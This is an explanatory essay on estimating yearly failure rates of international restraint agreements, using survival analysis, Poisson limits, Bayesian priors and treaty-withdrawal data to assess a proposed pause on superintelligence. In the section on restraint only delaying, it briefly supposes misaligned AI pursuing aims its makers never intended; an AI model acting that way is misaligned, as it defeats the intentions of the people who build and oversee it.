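# Estimating yearly failure rates of international restraint agreements from the historical record

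## What a yearly failure rate is and why an AI agreement needs one

Many international agreements commit states to refrain from things they could do, such as stockpiling nerve gas or making chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Some researchers propose a similar agreement for artificial intelligence. The United States, China and as many other countries as possible would halt or limit work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until someone knows how to build it safely. How likely would such an agreement be to fail in any one year?

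A *restraint regime* is an international agreement under which states refrain from something they could do, together with any body that runs the agreement. Its *hazard rate*, or yearly failure rate, is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year fails during that year. For example, if 100 agreements begin together and 10 fail in the first year and 9 in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 agreements were still standing when the second year began. The *survival probability* is the chance that a regime has not failed by a given time.

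A "chance of failure" means almost nothing without a stated period. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on nuclear risk, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it has no meaning without a period such as one year. Similarly, "this treaty will probably fail" may be true of nearly every treaty ever signed, but a government can't learn from it whether to expect failure in five years or fifty.

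A *base rate* is how often something has happened across a set of past cases. If a group of old agreements was in force for a combined 200 years and five failed, their base rate of failure is 2.5% a year. The set of past cases is called the *reference class* when someone applies its rate to a new case. People often choose a reference class without using the term. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) describes listeners who tell him that nobody could ever ban AI research. He thinks they are judging by the AI industry, which has had almost no regulation, and suggests looking at fields where governments do forbid research, such as biological weapons. Scher is arguing about what is thinkable and doesn't calculate a rate, but the same choice of comparison would raise or lower a calculated one.

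### How yearly risks compound

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays the same every year. Call it h. A regime gets through one year with probability 1 − h, through two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and through n years with probability

S(n) = (1 − h)^n

where S(n) is the survival probability after n years. Three rates give these results:

| Yearly failure rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
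|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | under 1% |

At a failure rate of 1% a year, a regime has even odds of lasting about 69 years. At 3% the figure is 23 years, and at 5% it is between 13 and 14. So a disagreement over a couple of percentage points is about whether the agreement will outlast the officials who signed it.

When risks are small, adding the rates gives a good estimate of the total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, gives the example of a 1% risk every month for a year. The rates add up to 12%, but the true probability is about 11%, because something that has already happened in March cannot happen for the first time in June. The risk in that example is an AI catastrophe, which is separate from the risk of an agreement failing, since an agreement can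 fail without a catastrophe following. Adding the rates also shows that the yearly rate matters only together with the number of years the agreement has to last. A 5% rate for five years and a 1% rate for 25 years give almost the same survival probability, 77% and 78%.

### The argument that restraint only delays

One could argue from the last column of the table that restraint is not a solution. Any fixed yearly risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough period. On this argument, an agreement can only delay dangerous AI, and if that AI turns out to be misaligned, pursuing aims its makers never intended, the same disaster happens later.

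The argument that a yearly risk compounds until disaster is almost certain predates concern about AI. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) traces it to the scientist and novelist C.P. Snow, who in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Campaigners for abolishing nuclear weapons have since illustrated it with coin flips. One flip gives heads half the time, but ten flips give at least one head 99.9% of the time. Snow's decade passed without a nuclear war. That counts against the high yearly rate he must have assumed, but not against compounding, because a much lower rate would also make war almost certain given enough time.

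The most explicit version for AI is in *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, a LessWrong essay. Its central idea is an "absorbing" state, a level of capability at which one actor's lead starts to reinforce itself and the contest ends for good. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances that somebody reaches that level in the first period, the second, the third. The chance that nobody ever does is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If no p equals 1, this product stays above zero only if the sum of the p's is finite. The essay argues that as computing power grows and more actors join in, the yearly chance is "likely bounded away from 0 or increasing". The sum would then grow without limit, and the product would shrink to zero.

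The essay then draws a conclusion from this that seems too strong. Game theorists explain that rivals can keep cooperating when each side gains more from continued play than from cheating now. This requires only a high enough chance of another round after each one, even if the game is sure to end some day, but the essay treats it as requiring some chance that the game goes on for ever. The essay's arithmetic about survival is still sound if the yearly chance of failure never dwindles.

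Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by a different argument. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build an AI that could destroy the world. If all the powerful actors hold back together, that "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it". If so, the hazard rate rises each year, which is worse than the constant rate in the table. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to both hardware and software progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes the ban that he and Nate Soares now call for as covering both computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, which is roughly the exception he allowed.

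The argument also holds only if a single failure is final. Failures of ordinary treaties often aren't, because states can negotiate a replacement. Whether an AI agreement could be restored would depend on what somebody built during the lapse. If the agreement lapsed for six months and nobody trained a dangerous system, the damage would be repairable, and a yearly failure rate that counted the lapse would overstate the danger.

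### Three ways to resist it

Someone who accepts the arithmetic can still dispute how high the yearly rate is, whether it stays constant, or how many years the world needs the restraint to last.

An agreement with a low enough yearly failure rate will probably last as long as it is needed. It needs a rate of about 0.35% for a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, and about 0.1% for a 90% chance of lasting a century. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that fear will keep rival great powers in such an agreement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that leaders who expect themselves and their children to die from superintelligence "will sincerely stick to a treaty".

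In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith explains how mutual restraint could be stable without much outside enforcement. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the government does better by rushing too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so the government may well prefer to hold back as well. If both governments see the risks this way, neither wants to be the first to leave the agreement. Carlsmith notes that real governments may hold other beliefs, and one that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does. Keeping the yearly failure rate to a fraction of a percent therefore seems to require the fear of extinction to last through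 every change of leadership in every government that matters, which is a lot to expect over 30 years.

The argument does not apply to a rate that falls with time. The Strategist reports a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that if the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total chance for all time is only 5% (1% divided by 0.2). If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would be 2%, although campaigners sometimes object, correctly, that the yearly risk would never reach zero. The article also argues that the years are not independent. It says nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because people had reacted to the Cuban missile crisis, which had made war more likely in 1962.

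An AI agreement may not settle down in the same way, because advancing technology makes it harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while both countries honour a pause, so a country that breaks out in secret needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less and less time to respond. In one worked example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact durations deserve little trust, but it is hard to dismiss the finding that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows.

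Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to find would shrink at the same pace, to less than a two-hundredth of its original size after five years. This is why their draft agreement restricts research as well as chips.

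The remaining reply is that the regime doesn't have to last for ever. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), most proposals to limit AI envision an end, because a permanent limit would give up the technology's benefits. The proposed lengths vary widely. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. At a 3% yearly failure rate, a five-year pause has an 86% chance of lasting its full term. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to stand until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. At the same 3% rate, an agreement has a 40% chance of lasting thirty years. Bostrom often finds an optimal wait of months or a few years, though he counts only the interests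 of people alive now, who are harmed by delay. He notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

This reply works only if people use the time. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that a pause leads to better understanding, which improves the odds once somebody does build the AI. The essay's author answered that it may only lead to more years of disagreement about whether the pause is working. If the commenter is right, even a regime that fails early has done some good. At a 3% hazard rate, a regime needed for 30 years lasts for about 20 of them on average. Carlsmith likewise holds that limited or temporary success can make a significant difference. Bostrom also worries about the opposite, that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban. For anyone who shares that worry, a very low hazard rate is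 partly bad news.

### Why the answer needs data

Reasoning alone can put only loose limits on a yearly rate. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman set such limits for nuclear war. He wrote that a risk of 1% a day is too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year, and that one in a million per year is too low, because it implies that deterrence could work for about a million years. A similar exercise for treaties might leave a range from 0.1% to 10% a year. A treaty would have a 97% chance of surviving 30 years at the low end and a 4% chance at the high end. That range covers every position in the dispute, and narrowing it requires counting past failures.

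No existing dataset directly records the failure of restraint regimes. Scholars have instead recorded three related events: *withdrawal*, one member's lawful departure; *termination*, the end of an agreement or organization as a whole; and *violation*, a breach of a main obligation by a state still bound by it. The same episode can count very differently depending on which event is recorded. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize that withdrawal as legitimate. A list of terminations omits the episode because the treaty still stands, while a list of withdrawals includes it as a disputed entry. Someone concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons would still call it a serious failure.

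Finke distinguishes agreements that end because they have achieved their purpose from those that a member wants to leave even though they haven't. A count of terminations that includes both will overstate the number of failures. Some failures, however, would barely appear in the records. Scher and colleagues single out two threats, secret state projects inside the agreement and countries outside it. A secret project is a violation, but it is recorded only if somebody discovers it. A country that never joined can neither withdraw from the agreement nor violate it. Estimating a yearly rate for an AI agreement therefore requires using all three kinds of record and judging at each step which recorded events would have let a state build what the agreement forbade.

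## How to turn a list of agreements into a yearly rate

A researcher can calculate a yearly failure rate from a list of past agreements and their start and end dates with a single division. Most of the work is in deciding what to count and judging how far to trust a rate that may be based on four or five failures.

### Choosing the event and the unit

The rate can depend heavily on which endings count as failures. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, collected 304 two-country military alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Violation ended 34% of them, and the partners renegotiated another 25%. A further 16% ended because they had served their purpose, and 11% because an outside power conquered a member. Counting all four kinds of ending as failures gives a rate two and a half times as high as counting only violations. For an AI agreement, renegotiation could be a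 success or a failure, depending on whether the new terms are tighter or looser.

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, recommends an event that nobody can misclassify. Death from any cause is safer to record than death from one disease. Termination has the same advantage for treaties, because it is usually clear whether a treaty is in force, but it is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working.

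Violations come closer to what matters, but they are harder to count. Observers disagree about what counts as a breach, and a treaty can be breached many times, though it can end only once. In *Event History Methods*, a chapter for social scientists, Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey (2010) warn against treating repeated events as independent. Their example is a child in foster care, whose fifth placement may not carry the same risk as the first. The same is probably true of a state's first and fifth breaches, so a researcher has to say whether the rate covers first violations or all violations.

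A yearly rate depends on whether the unit is a member or the whole treaty, as well as on which event is counted. If a treaty has 30 members and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaving in any one year, the chance that at least one leaves that year is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. Either 0.5% or 14% could appear in print as the treaty's "yearly withdrawal rate". A reader who mistook the 0.5% for the rate of the whole treaty would give it an 86% chance of getting through 30 years without losing a member, when the correct figure is about 1%.

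Governments don't decide independently, though. For example, three military-run states left the West African bloc in January 2025 (United Nations University, 2026). Exits can also cluster across agreements, because one government may leave many at once. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) mentions recent announcements of withdrawals from dozens of international bodies.

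Shared shocks of this kind lower the chance that anyone leaves in a given year and raise the chance that many leave together. In the extreme case, where all 30 members always leave at the same moment, the chance of at least one exit is only 0.5%. In a less extreme case, suppose that one year in a hundred brings a crisis in which each member has a 30% chance of leaving, and that in every other year each has a 0.2% chance. Each member's average is still about 0.5% a year, but the chance of at least one exit is now about 7%, half the chance under independence. The chance that five or more leave in the same year is about 1%, compared with less than one in two million under independence. The average rate per member is not enough to tell these cases apart.

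Whether one exit is a failure depends on who leaves. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawal is generally linked to the death of an organization, because on average no single member is critical and the remaining members may band together. They are sceptical of a link even when several states leave, although an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that several departures raise the risk of death.

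This is less reassuring for a restraint regime between rivals. An organization that loses its largest member can keep serving the others, but in Carlsmith's example a government holds back only because its rival does too. If the United States and China are the only members whose departure would end an AI agreement, and each has a 0.5% yearly chance of leaving, the agreement's hazard rate from withdrawal is about 1%. With five such members it is about 2.5%. Smaller members could join or leave without much effect, unless they had the chips to build what the agreement forbids.

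Some states leave an agreement only because another has left. Their departures raise the average rate per member but don't add to the chance that somebody leaves first. If the first departure by a critical member is enough to end the agreement, a rate that includes the followers will be too high.

### Failures divided by exposure

*Exposure* is the total number of years during which the agreements on a list could have failed and been seen to fail. The basic estimate of the hazard rate is

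λ = d / T

where d is the number of failures and T is the exposure. Ten invented agreements will show how it works. Four of them failed, at ages 5, 9, 14 and 22. The other six are still standing, at ages 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The failed agreements contribute 50 years of exposure and the standing ones 210, which makes 260 agreement-years. Four failures in 260 years is a rate of 1.54% a year.

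The yearly rate should count the years that standing agreements have lasted as well as the years before the others failed, which gives 4/260, or 1.54%. Using only the four agreements that failed, which lasted 12.5 years on average, gives 8% a year, more than five times too high. An agreement would have a 9% chance of lasting 30 years at the 8% rate, compared with 63% at 1.54%. Leaving out the standing agreements is an easy mistake to make because a history of failed treaties doesn't include the 210 years during which the others held. Treating the six standing agreements as if they had all ended today also overstates the rate, but by less, giving 10/260, or 3.8%.

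Knowing that four out of ten agreements failed doesn't help much without knowing how long they were observed. Clark and colleagues make the same point about a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients in one group relapsed and 69% in the other. Half the patients had relapsed by 232 days in the first group and by 402 days in the second, a difference the percentages don't show.

There is a reason for dividing by exposure in particular. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, an agreement survives to age t with probability e^(−λt), and the probability density for failing at exactly age t is λe^(−λt). Multiplying these terms over the whole list gives

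λ^d × e^(−λT)

which is the likelihood of the record, meaning how probable that record would be for each possible value of λ. It is highest at λ = d/T. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, a guide for forecasters, build the same kind of product for large earthquakes in Chile. Their seven quiet years since the latest earthquake enter it as e^(−7λ), just as the years of a standing treaty do.

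They also warn that if the exposure period starts at the earliest known event, that event should not count as a failure, because it was certain to be in the sample. If a list of broken treaties starts with a famous collapse because it is the earliest anyone remembers, counting that collapse makes the total one too high.

Strictly, λ is a continuous rate, and the chance of failing within one year is

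p = 1 − exp(−λ)

Converting the rate to a probability makes little difference when the rate is low. For example, the 1.54% becomes 1.53%. It matters more when the rate is high. A rate of 0.5 failures a year means a 39% chance of failing in the first year, and a rate of 2 means an 86% chance, which would be 200% without the conversion.

Four failures is a small count, and chance could easily have made it two or seven. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the number of failures follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the expected count is known. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a set of teaching notes, tabulates the range of expected counts consistent with each observed count. For four events, the 95% limits are 1.09 and 10.24. If the expected count were 1.09, there would be a 2.5% chance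 of four or more events, and if it were 10.24, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. Dividing both limits by 260 gives a yearly rate between 0.4% and 3.9%. The corresponding chance of lasting 30 years ranges from 88% to 31%.

More data narrows the range slowly. Twenty failures in 1,300 agreement-years would give the same rate of 1.54%, with limits of 0.9% and 2.4%. These limits account only for chance. If a single war caused three of the four failures in the example, the list contains closer to two independent failures than four, and the uncertainty is greater than the table of limits suggests.

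### Agreements that are still standing

An agreement is *right-censored* if it is still standing when observation stops, so that its full lifetime is unknown. Right-censoring does not bias the estimate as long as the reason observation stopped is unrelated to the agreement's chance of failing. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who drop out of a trial because the drug is poisoning them. The standard methods fail in that case because those patients differ from the ones who stay. A treaty list would have a similar problem if its compiler stopped following agreements once their members stopped meeting. Those agreements are presumably closer to collapse than active ones, so the estimated failure rate would be too low. These methods also cannot by themselves correct for left truncation, the absence of agreements that failed before the record began.

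Dividing failures by exposure forces a single rate on agreements of every age. The *Kaplan–Meier curve* avoids this by estimating the survival probability directly from the list. At each age when something failed, the researcher counts the agreements still under observation just before that age and works out what share of them got past it. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival probability up to that age. Here is the curve for the ten invented agreements, beside the survival probability at a constant rate of 1.54%:

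| Age | Agreements under observation | Share getting past this age | Kaplan–Meier survival | Survival at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% | 93% |
| 9 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% | 87% |
| 14 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% | 81% |
| 22 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% | 71% |
| 60 | 1 | 1/1 | 55% | 40% |

The agreement that is now 10 years old counts in the first two rows as one more agreement that got past ages 5 and 9. It then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will reach 14.

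The curve falls faster than the constant rate up to age 22 and then stays flat, but this is only weak evidence that agreements grow safer with age. The example has 92 agreement-years after age 22 without a failure, which would happen about one time in four at a constant rate of 1.54%. Past age 50 the whole curve depends on one agreement. Clark and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is often large at this end of the curve, and they suggest cutting the plot off early.

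### Different ways of ending

So far the example has treated every ending as a failure. Suppose instead that the agreements that ended at ages 5 and 14 collapsed, the one that ended at 9 did so because its work was done, and the members replaced the last one, at 22, with a stronger treaty. These different ways of ending are called *competing risks*, and each has its own hazard rate, which is the number of endings of that kind divided by the same total exposure of 260 years. Collapse has a rate of 2/260, or 0.77% a year, and completion and replacement have rates of 0.38% each. Before rounding, the three rates add up to the original 1.54%.

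Turning the rate of collapse into a chance of collapse over many years is difficult because completed and replaced agreements can't be treated as right-censored, as if the researcher had merely lost track of them. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains the same problem in medicine. In a study of how many patients develop a cancer, a patient who dies of something else can't be treated like one who moves away, because the one who moved away may still develop the cancer. Similarly, nobody can break a treaty that has already been completed.

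The first step is to calculate the chance that an agreement has avoided every kind of ending up to a given age. The second is to multiply that chance by the share of remaining agreements that end in the way being studied at that age, then add up the results across all ages. In the example, one of ten agreements collapsed at age 5, which contributes 10%. Just before age 14, an agreement had an 80% chance of still standing, and one of the seven under observation then collapsed, which contributes 80% × 1/7, or 11.4%. The chance of collapse by age 22 is therefore 21.4%, compared with 22.9% under the simple approach.

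That gap is small because few of the agreements ended in other ways, but it can be much larger. If an agreement has a 3% yearly rate of collapse and a 5% yearly rate of finishing its work, ignoring the second rate gives a 59% chance of collapse within 30 years. Including it gives 34%, because most such agreements finish their work before they can collapse. The lower figure is the relevant one for a pause meant to end once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, provided the 5% is realistic. An optimist about safety research will therefore estimate a lower chance of collapse than a pessimist using the same historical rate.

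Separate rates are also useful because different endings have different causes. Leeds and Savun found that democracies seem less likely to violate their alliances and that alliances with a fixed term are easier to renegotiate. A feature that prevents violation but encourages renegotiation might appear to make no difference if all endings are counted in a single rate.

### When nothing has failed yet

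Some of the most interesting agreements have never failed, so the basic estimate of their failure rate is 0/T, or zero, which is not credible. Doctors have the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet killed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple remedy for surgeons, called the *rule of three*. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

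For agreements, n becomes the number of failure-free years. With a hazard rate λ, the chance of no failure in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. The limit is 12% a year for an agreement with 25 failure-free years and 6% for one with 50. Lowering it to 0.35% a year, the rate that gives a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, would take more than 850 failure-free agreement-years.

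The 3/T figure is an upper limit and makes a poor estimate, even if using it as one feels prudent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how this caution can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the paper's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate had made the disorder look less likely. A government that planned on a 12% yearly failure rate for a treaty with 25 years without a failure could make a similar mistake, and give up on a treaty that would probably have held.

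*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes this worse. Suppose an AI agreement fails if any of three inspection bodies fails, and all three have worked without failure for the same 25 years. Adding their separate limits gives 36% a year. But the group as a whole has also gone 25 years without a failure, so its limit is 12%.

A Bayesian estimate gives a best guess along with a limit. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the new data comes in, and updates it. For yearly rates the convenient choice is the gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying this by the likelihood λ^d × e^(−λT) gives another gamma distribution, in which a has become a + d and b has become b + T. The new average rate is

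(a + d) / (b + T)

so the prior works as if somebody had already watched agreements for b years and seen a failures.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend what amounts to a = 1 and b = 0, which adds one imaginary failure and no imaginary years to the record. After T clean years, the chance of another t clean years is then 1/(1 + t/T). An agreement with 25 clean years has a 45% chance of lasting 30 more, and one with 50 has a 63% chance. They designed the formula to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S events in N trials, so its answer depends on what counts as a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade and 52% if it is a year, while the new formula gives 50% whatever the unit.

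The rule does badly with young agreements. It would give a treaty with one clean year behind it a 50% chance of failing in the next, which is implausibly high. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before a failure, as would be the case for a new AI agreement.

Other supposedly neutral priors give different answers. Winkler and colleagues found that when the event has not yet occurred, the usual neutral priors give such different results that none can be called neutral. These priors also leave out information that most people have. In the form Winkler and colleagues examined, a neutral prior gives even odds that the yearly probability is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes of a treaty. The table shows the average yearly rate under five gamma priors, first for an agreement that has never failed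 and then for longer records with the 1.54% rate of the invented example.

| Prior | Prior average | 25 years, no failures | 50 years, no failures | 260 years, 4 failures | 2,600 years, 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | none | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | none | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| a = 1, b = 20 | 5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
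| a = 5, b = 100 | 5% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 40 failures on record, but with none it makes a fivefold difference to the estimated yearly rate, and another 25 years without a failure doesn't narrow that gap. Two people who agree on every fact about a treaty that has gone 25 years without a failure could still disagree about its chance of lasting 30 more, with one putting it at 81% (a = 1, b = 100) and the other at 34% (a = 5, b = 100).

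Winkler and colleagues conclude that the prior should include whatever people already know, which for a new treaty is mostly the record of older ones. With the ten invented agreements as the prior (a = 4, b = 260), a treaty with 25 clean years has an estimated yearly rate of 4/285, or 1.4%. An analyst who thinks the old agreements are only loosely comparable might give them a tenth of the weight (a = 0.4, b = 26). The estimate then falls to 0.8%, because the treaty's own clean record counts for more. Trusting the comparison less therefore makes the estimate more optimistic, which is probably not what the analyst intended.

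## How often states withdraw from treaties and international organizations

Treaty withdrawals are common overall, but the chance that a given state will leave a given treaty is very low. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calculated that since 1975 a state had withdrawn from a multilateral agreement (one with at least three members) about once every ten days. He also counted 32,021 ratifications, the acts by which states bind themselves to treaties, so those withdrawals came from a very large pool of memberships.

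### Three counts from United Nations records

Helfer's total was 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compiled the multilateral ratifications and withdrawals in the UN's public register of treaties. A third count comes from Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington. The totals are far apart:

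| Count | Period | Withdrawals | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | Multilateral treaties with a withdrawal clause |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | Multilateral treaties |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 572 | Departures that left other members bound |
| Schmidt, first exits | 1945–2010 | 222 | The first unilateral exit from each treaty |
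| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | over 4,800 | All publicly registered treaties |

Much of the difference comes from what each scholar counted as a withdrawal. Helfer counted every documented notice, including many with no political meaning. Foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from obsolete treaties, and a state that ratifies an updated treaty may automatically leave the old one. For example, ratifying the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age can end a state's membership of nine earlier agreements, which adds nine withdrawals to the count even though the state is cooperating more closely.

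Schmidt kept only unilateral exits, in which a state leaves while others stay bound and does not coordinate its departure with them. This removed three-fifths of the 1,430 withdrawals. The rule excludes the joint dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991, as well as Greece's departures from several economic agreements in 1981, when it joined the European Economic Community, which was already a party to them.

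Helfer excluded treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no withdrawal clause, and so missed departures like Indonesia's from the United Nations in 1965. He also excluded two-country treaties, because one side's withdrawal ends them. The UN records many more withdrawals from those treaties, which, along with the longer period, may explain much of Bang-Jensen's larger total.

Schmidt also counts more ratifications than Helfer. The total is 74,255 for 2,579 treaties, more than twice Helfer's figure, though the period is only six years longer. This is probably partly because Schmidt's category is broad and includes new states that inherit treaties and states that accept amendments. Dividing withdrawals by ratifications gives 4.8% with Helfer's figures and about a sixth of that, 0.8%, with Schmidt's unilateral exits, although both could be described as "the share of ratifications that end in withdrawal".

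### From counts to a yearly rate

Neither share is a yearly rate, because neither takes account of exposure. If states had ratified treaties at a steady pace from 1945 to 2010, the average ratification would have been in force for about 33 years by the end. They ratified more in later decades, so 25 years is a reasonable guess. On that assumption Schmidt's data contain 74,255 × 25, or about 1.86 million, ratification-years, and the rate of unilateral exit is

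572 / 1,860,000 = 0.03% a year

or about one exit for every 3,200 years of membership. Assuming 15 years in force raises the rate to 0.05%, and assuming 35 lowers it to 0.02%. The same calculation with Helfer's totals gives 0.19%. That is probably too high for judging failures, since it includes the housekeeping. Some of his withdrawals were also from treaties older than 1945, whose early ratifications are missing from his total.

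A 0.03% yearly chance of leaving is too low an estimate for a member of an AI agreement. At that rate, an agreement that depended on two members would last about 1,600 years on average before one of them left. Most treaties require little of their members, who have no reason to leave, and Schmidt acknowledges that the register includes departures from treaties of no political significance. The register also leaves out states that stop complying without sending a notice. States broke the treaty's own rules on notice in only 2 of the 222 first exits, which Schmidt takes as a sign that the register tends to miss the less lawful departures.

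For whole treaties, 222 first exits among 2,579 treaties is about 0.34% a year, again assuming 25 years in force. Helfer's data give a similar figure. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 37, or 14%, had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. Over roughly 57 years, that is 0.26% a year. Helfer noticed that older treaties were more likely to have lost a member and suggested that treaties may have a "shelf life", though older treaties have also had more years in which to lose one.

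Security treaties seem to lose members less often than average. Schmidt found that nine of 244 security treaties had lost at least one member, compared with 77 of 396 human rights treaties and 121 of 1,049 economic ones. On the same assumption, a security treaty has about a 0.15% chance per year of losing its first member, though with only nine cases the 95% interval is 0.07% to 0.28%. Bang-Jensen also found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones.

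Schmidt's data could overstate the risk that weapons agreements fail if governments take promises about weapons more seriously than promises about working hours. According to Helfer, arms control treaties are also unusual in requiring a state to explain why it is leaving. But the data could understate the risk, because a government that wants a forbidden weapon can cheat or never join instead of withdrawing. The data also stop in 2010 and omit two-country treaties, the form that the United States and Soviet Union used for most of their nuclear limits.

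A state that leaves a treaty loses a little cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often remaining members and outsiders joined treaties that the departing state already belonged to, before and after it left. Members joined 7.9% fewer over the next seven years, and outsiders did not react. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 339 ratifications instead of 368. When the state had left a security or economic treaty, members also joined fewer of its treaties on other subjects. A loss of this size would hardly deter a government that hoped to gain a decisive military lead by leaving an AI agreement, though its rivals could respond in ways that a count of ratifications doesn't measure.

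### Leaving an organization

An AI agreement would probably need a permanent body to run inspections, so departures from international organizations are a useful second record. Writing in Good Authority, a political science publication, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report 488 exits from such organizations between 1914 and 2022. In 101 of these, the other members suspended a state, usually after a coup or a similar political breakdown. The other 387 were withdrawals, by 127 countries from 90 of the 534 organizations in the dataset. The dataset includes only organizations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, so a two-country deal between the United States and China would not qualify.

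Countries withdrew from at least one international organization in 2% of country-years (one country observed for one year). The rate per membership is much lower, because a country belongs to dozens of organizations at once and leaving any of them counts. Assuming an average of 50 memberships per country, the rate is about 2% / 50, or 0.04% a year, close to the 0.03% from Schmidt's treaties. This estimate is slightly too low, because a country that leaves several organizations in one year is counted only once.

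Withdrawal rates also differ greatly between countries. The United States has left 18 formal organizations since 1919 and now belongs to about 90. If it had belonged to 90 for the whole period, its rate would be 18 / (90 × 107), or 0.19% a year. It certainly belonged to fewer for some of that time, so the true rate must be higher. The country whose membership would matter most to an AI agreement therefore has a withdrawal rate at least four or five times the average. Bang-Jensen found similar differences for treaties, with Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily involved in international cooperation, among the states most prone to leave, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined.

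### Why states leave, and whether they come back

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states are especially likely to withdraw from an organization if their preferences have drifted away from those of the other members, or if they are losing power and would rather force a renegotiation now than wait until their position is weaker. They found no general link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism. Populist leaders complain more about international organizations but don't leave them at a higher rate.

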